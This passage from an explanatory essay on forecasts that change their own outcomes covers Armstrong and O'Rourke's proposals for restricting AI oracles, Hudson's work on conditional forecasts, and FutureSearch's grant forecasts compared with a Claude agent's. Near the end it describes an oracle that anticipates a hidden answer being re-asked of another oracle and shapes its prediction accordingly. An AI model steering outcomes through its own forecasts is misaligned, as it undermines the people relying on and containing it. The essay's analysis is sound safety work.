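Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest restricting an oracle to a short list of safe answers. People do read these answers, so the question should be one whose best answer stays the same after they hear it. For the bill, "probably won't pass" remains the best answer, because the bill has a 20% chance of passing if nobody hears the forecast and a 30% chance if supporters hear it and take it to mean 20%. Merton's bank would be a bad subject, because either answer could come true as a result of people believing it.

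### Unlisted reactions, untested conditions and leaks

Conditional forecasts can fail when people react in ways that the question doesn't mention. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* considers 18 AI safety proposals at three funding levels each. One outcome was whether the campaign group ControlAI would have 250 parliamentarians from certain countries listed as supporters by the end of 2028. The forecast was 39% if the user gave nothing, 54% with a donation of $250,000 and 70% with $1 million.

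These forecasts account for how other funders would react to the user's donation, but FutureSearch also published them. If another donor reads them and gives ControlAI $1 million, ControlAI's chances rise even if the user gives nothing, so the 39% forecast is too low. Adding "and nobody else donates because of this forecast" to the condition would fix this, but every added detail makes the condition less likely to be met.

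Hudson describes a similar problem with a diner who asks for forecasts about restaurants without specifying the dishes. A prediction that the diner won't enjoy the meal might lead them to order something cheap. A more detailed list of options would help, although someone still has to think of the options that matter. Hudson shows that a decision maker can search a long list by repeatedly dividing it in half, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 options.

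Forecasts for conditions that never occur can't be checked. Each of the 18 organisations will receive only one level of funding, so results will be available for at most 18 of the 54 forecasts. This matters because systems can disagree considerably. FutureSearch gave a standard Claude agent the same causal instructions for three of the proposals, and the agent's forecasts for no donation were 4, 16 and 17 points higher than FutureSearch's. The 17-point difference, for the GPAI Policy Lab, was larger than the 16-point effect FutureSearch expected from full funding. Some of the disagreement may cancel out when a donor compares funding levels, but the results won't show which system was right about the effect of a donation.

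Hudson's theory includes a rule that rewards honest forecasts for every option, even those the decision maker is unlikely to take. Under this rule, the decision maker chooses an option on which the forecasters disagree whenever there is one. But real forecasters always disagree slightly, so the decision maker would choose almost arbitrarily.

Hiding a forecast doesn't help if people can get the same information elsewhere. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after hiding the first one's answer. If the first oracle anticipates this, it will predict what happens when people read the second oracle's answer. This is hard to avoid with AI forecasters, because copies of a model give similar answers and anyone can consult another system built on the same model. If two operators each hide 1% of their forecasts independently, they will both hide the forecast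 for only about one question in 10,000. They could agree to hide the same ones, but they would also have to avoid trading on the hidden forecasts, because their trades could affect market prices and so reveal what the forecasts said.
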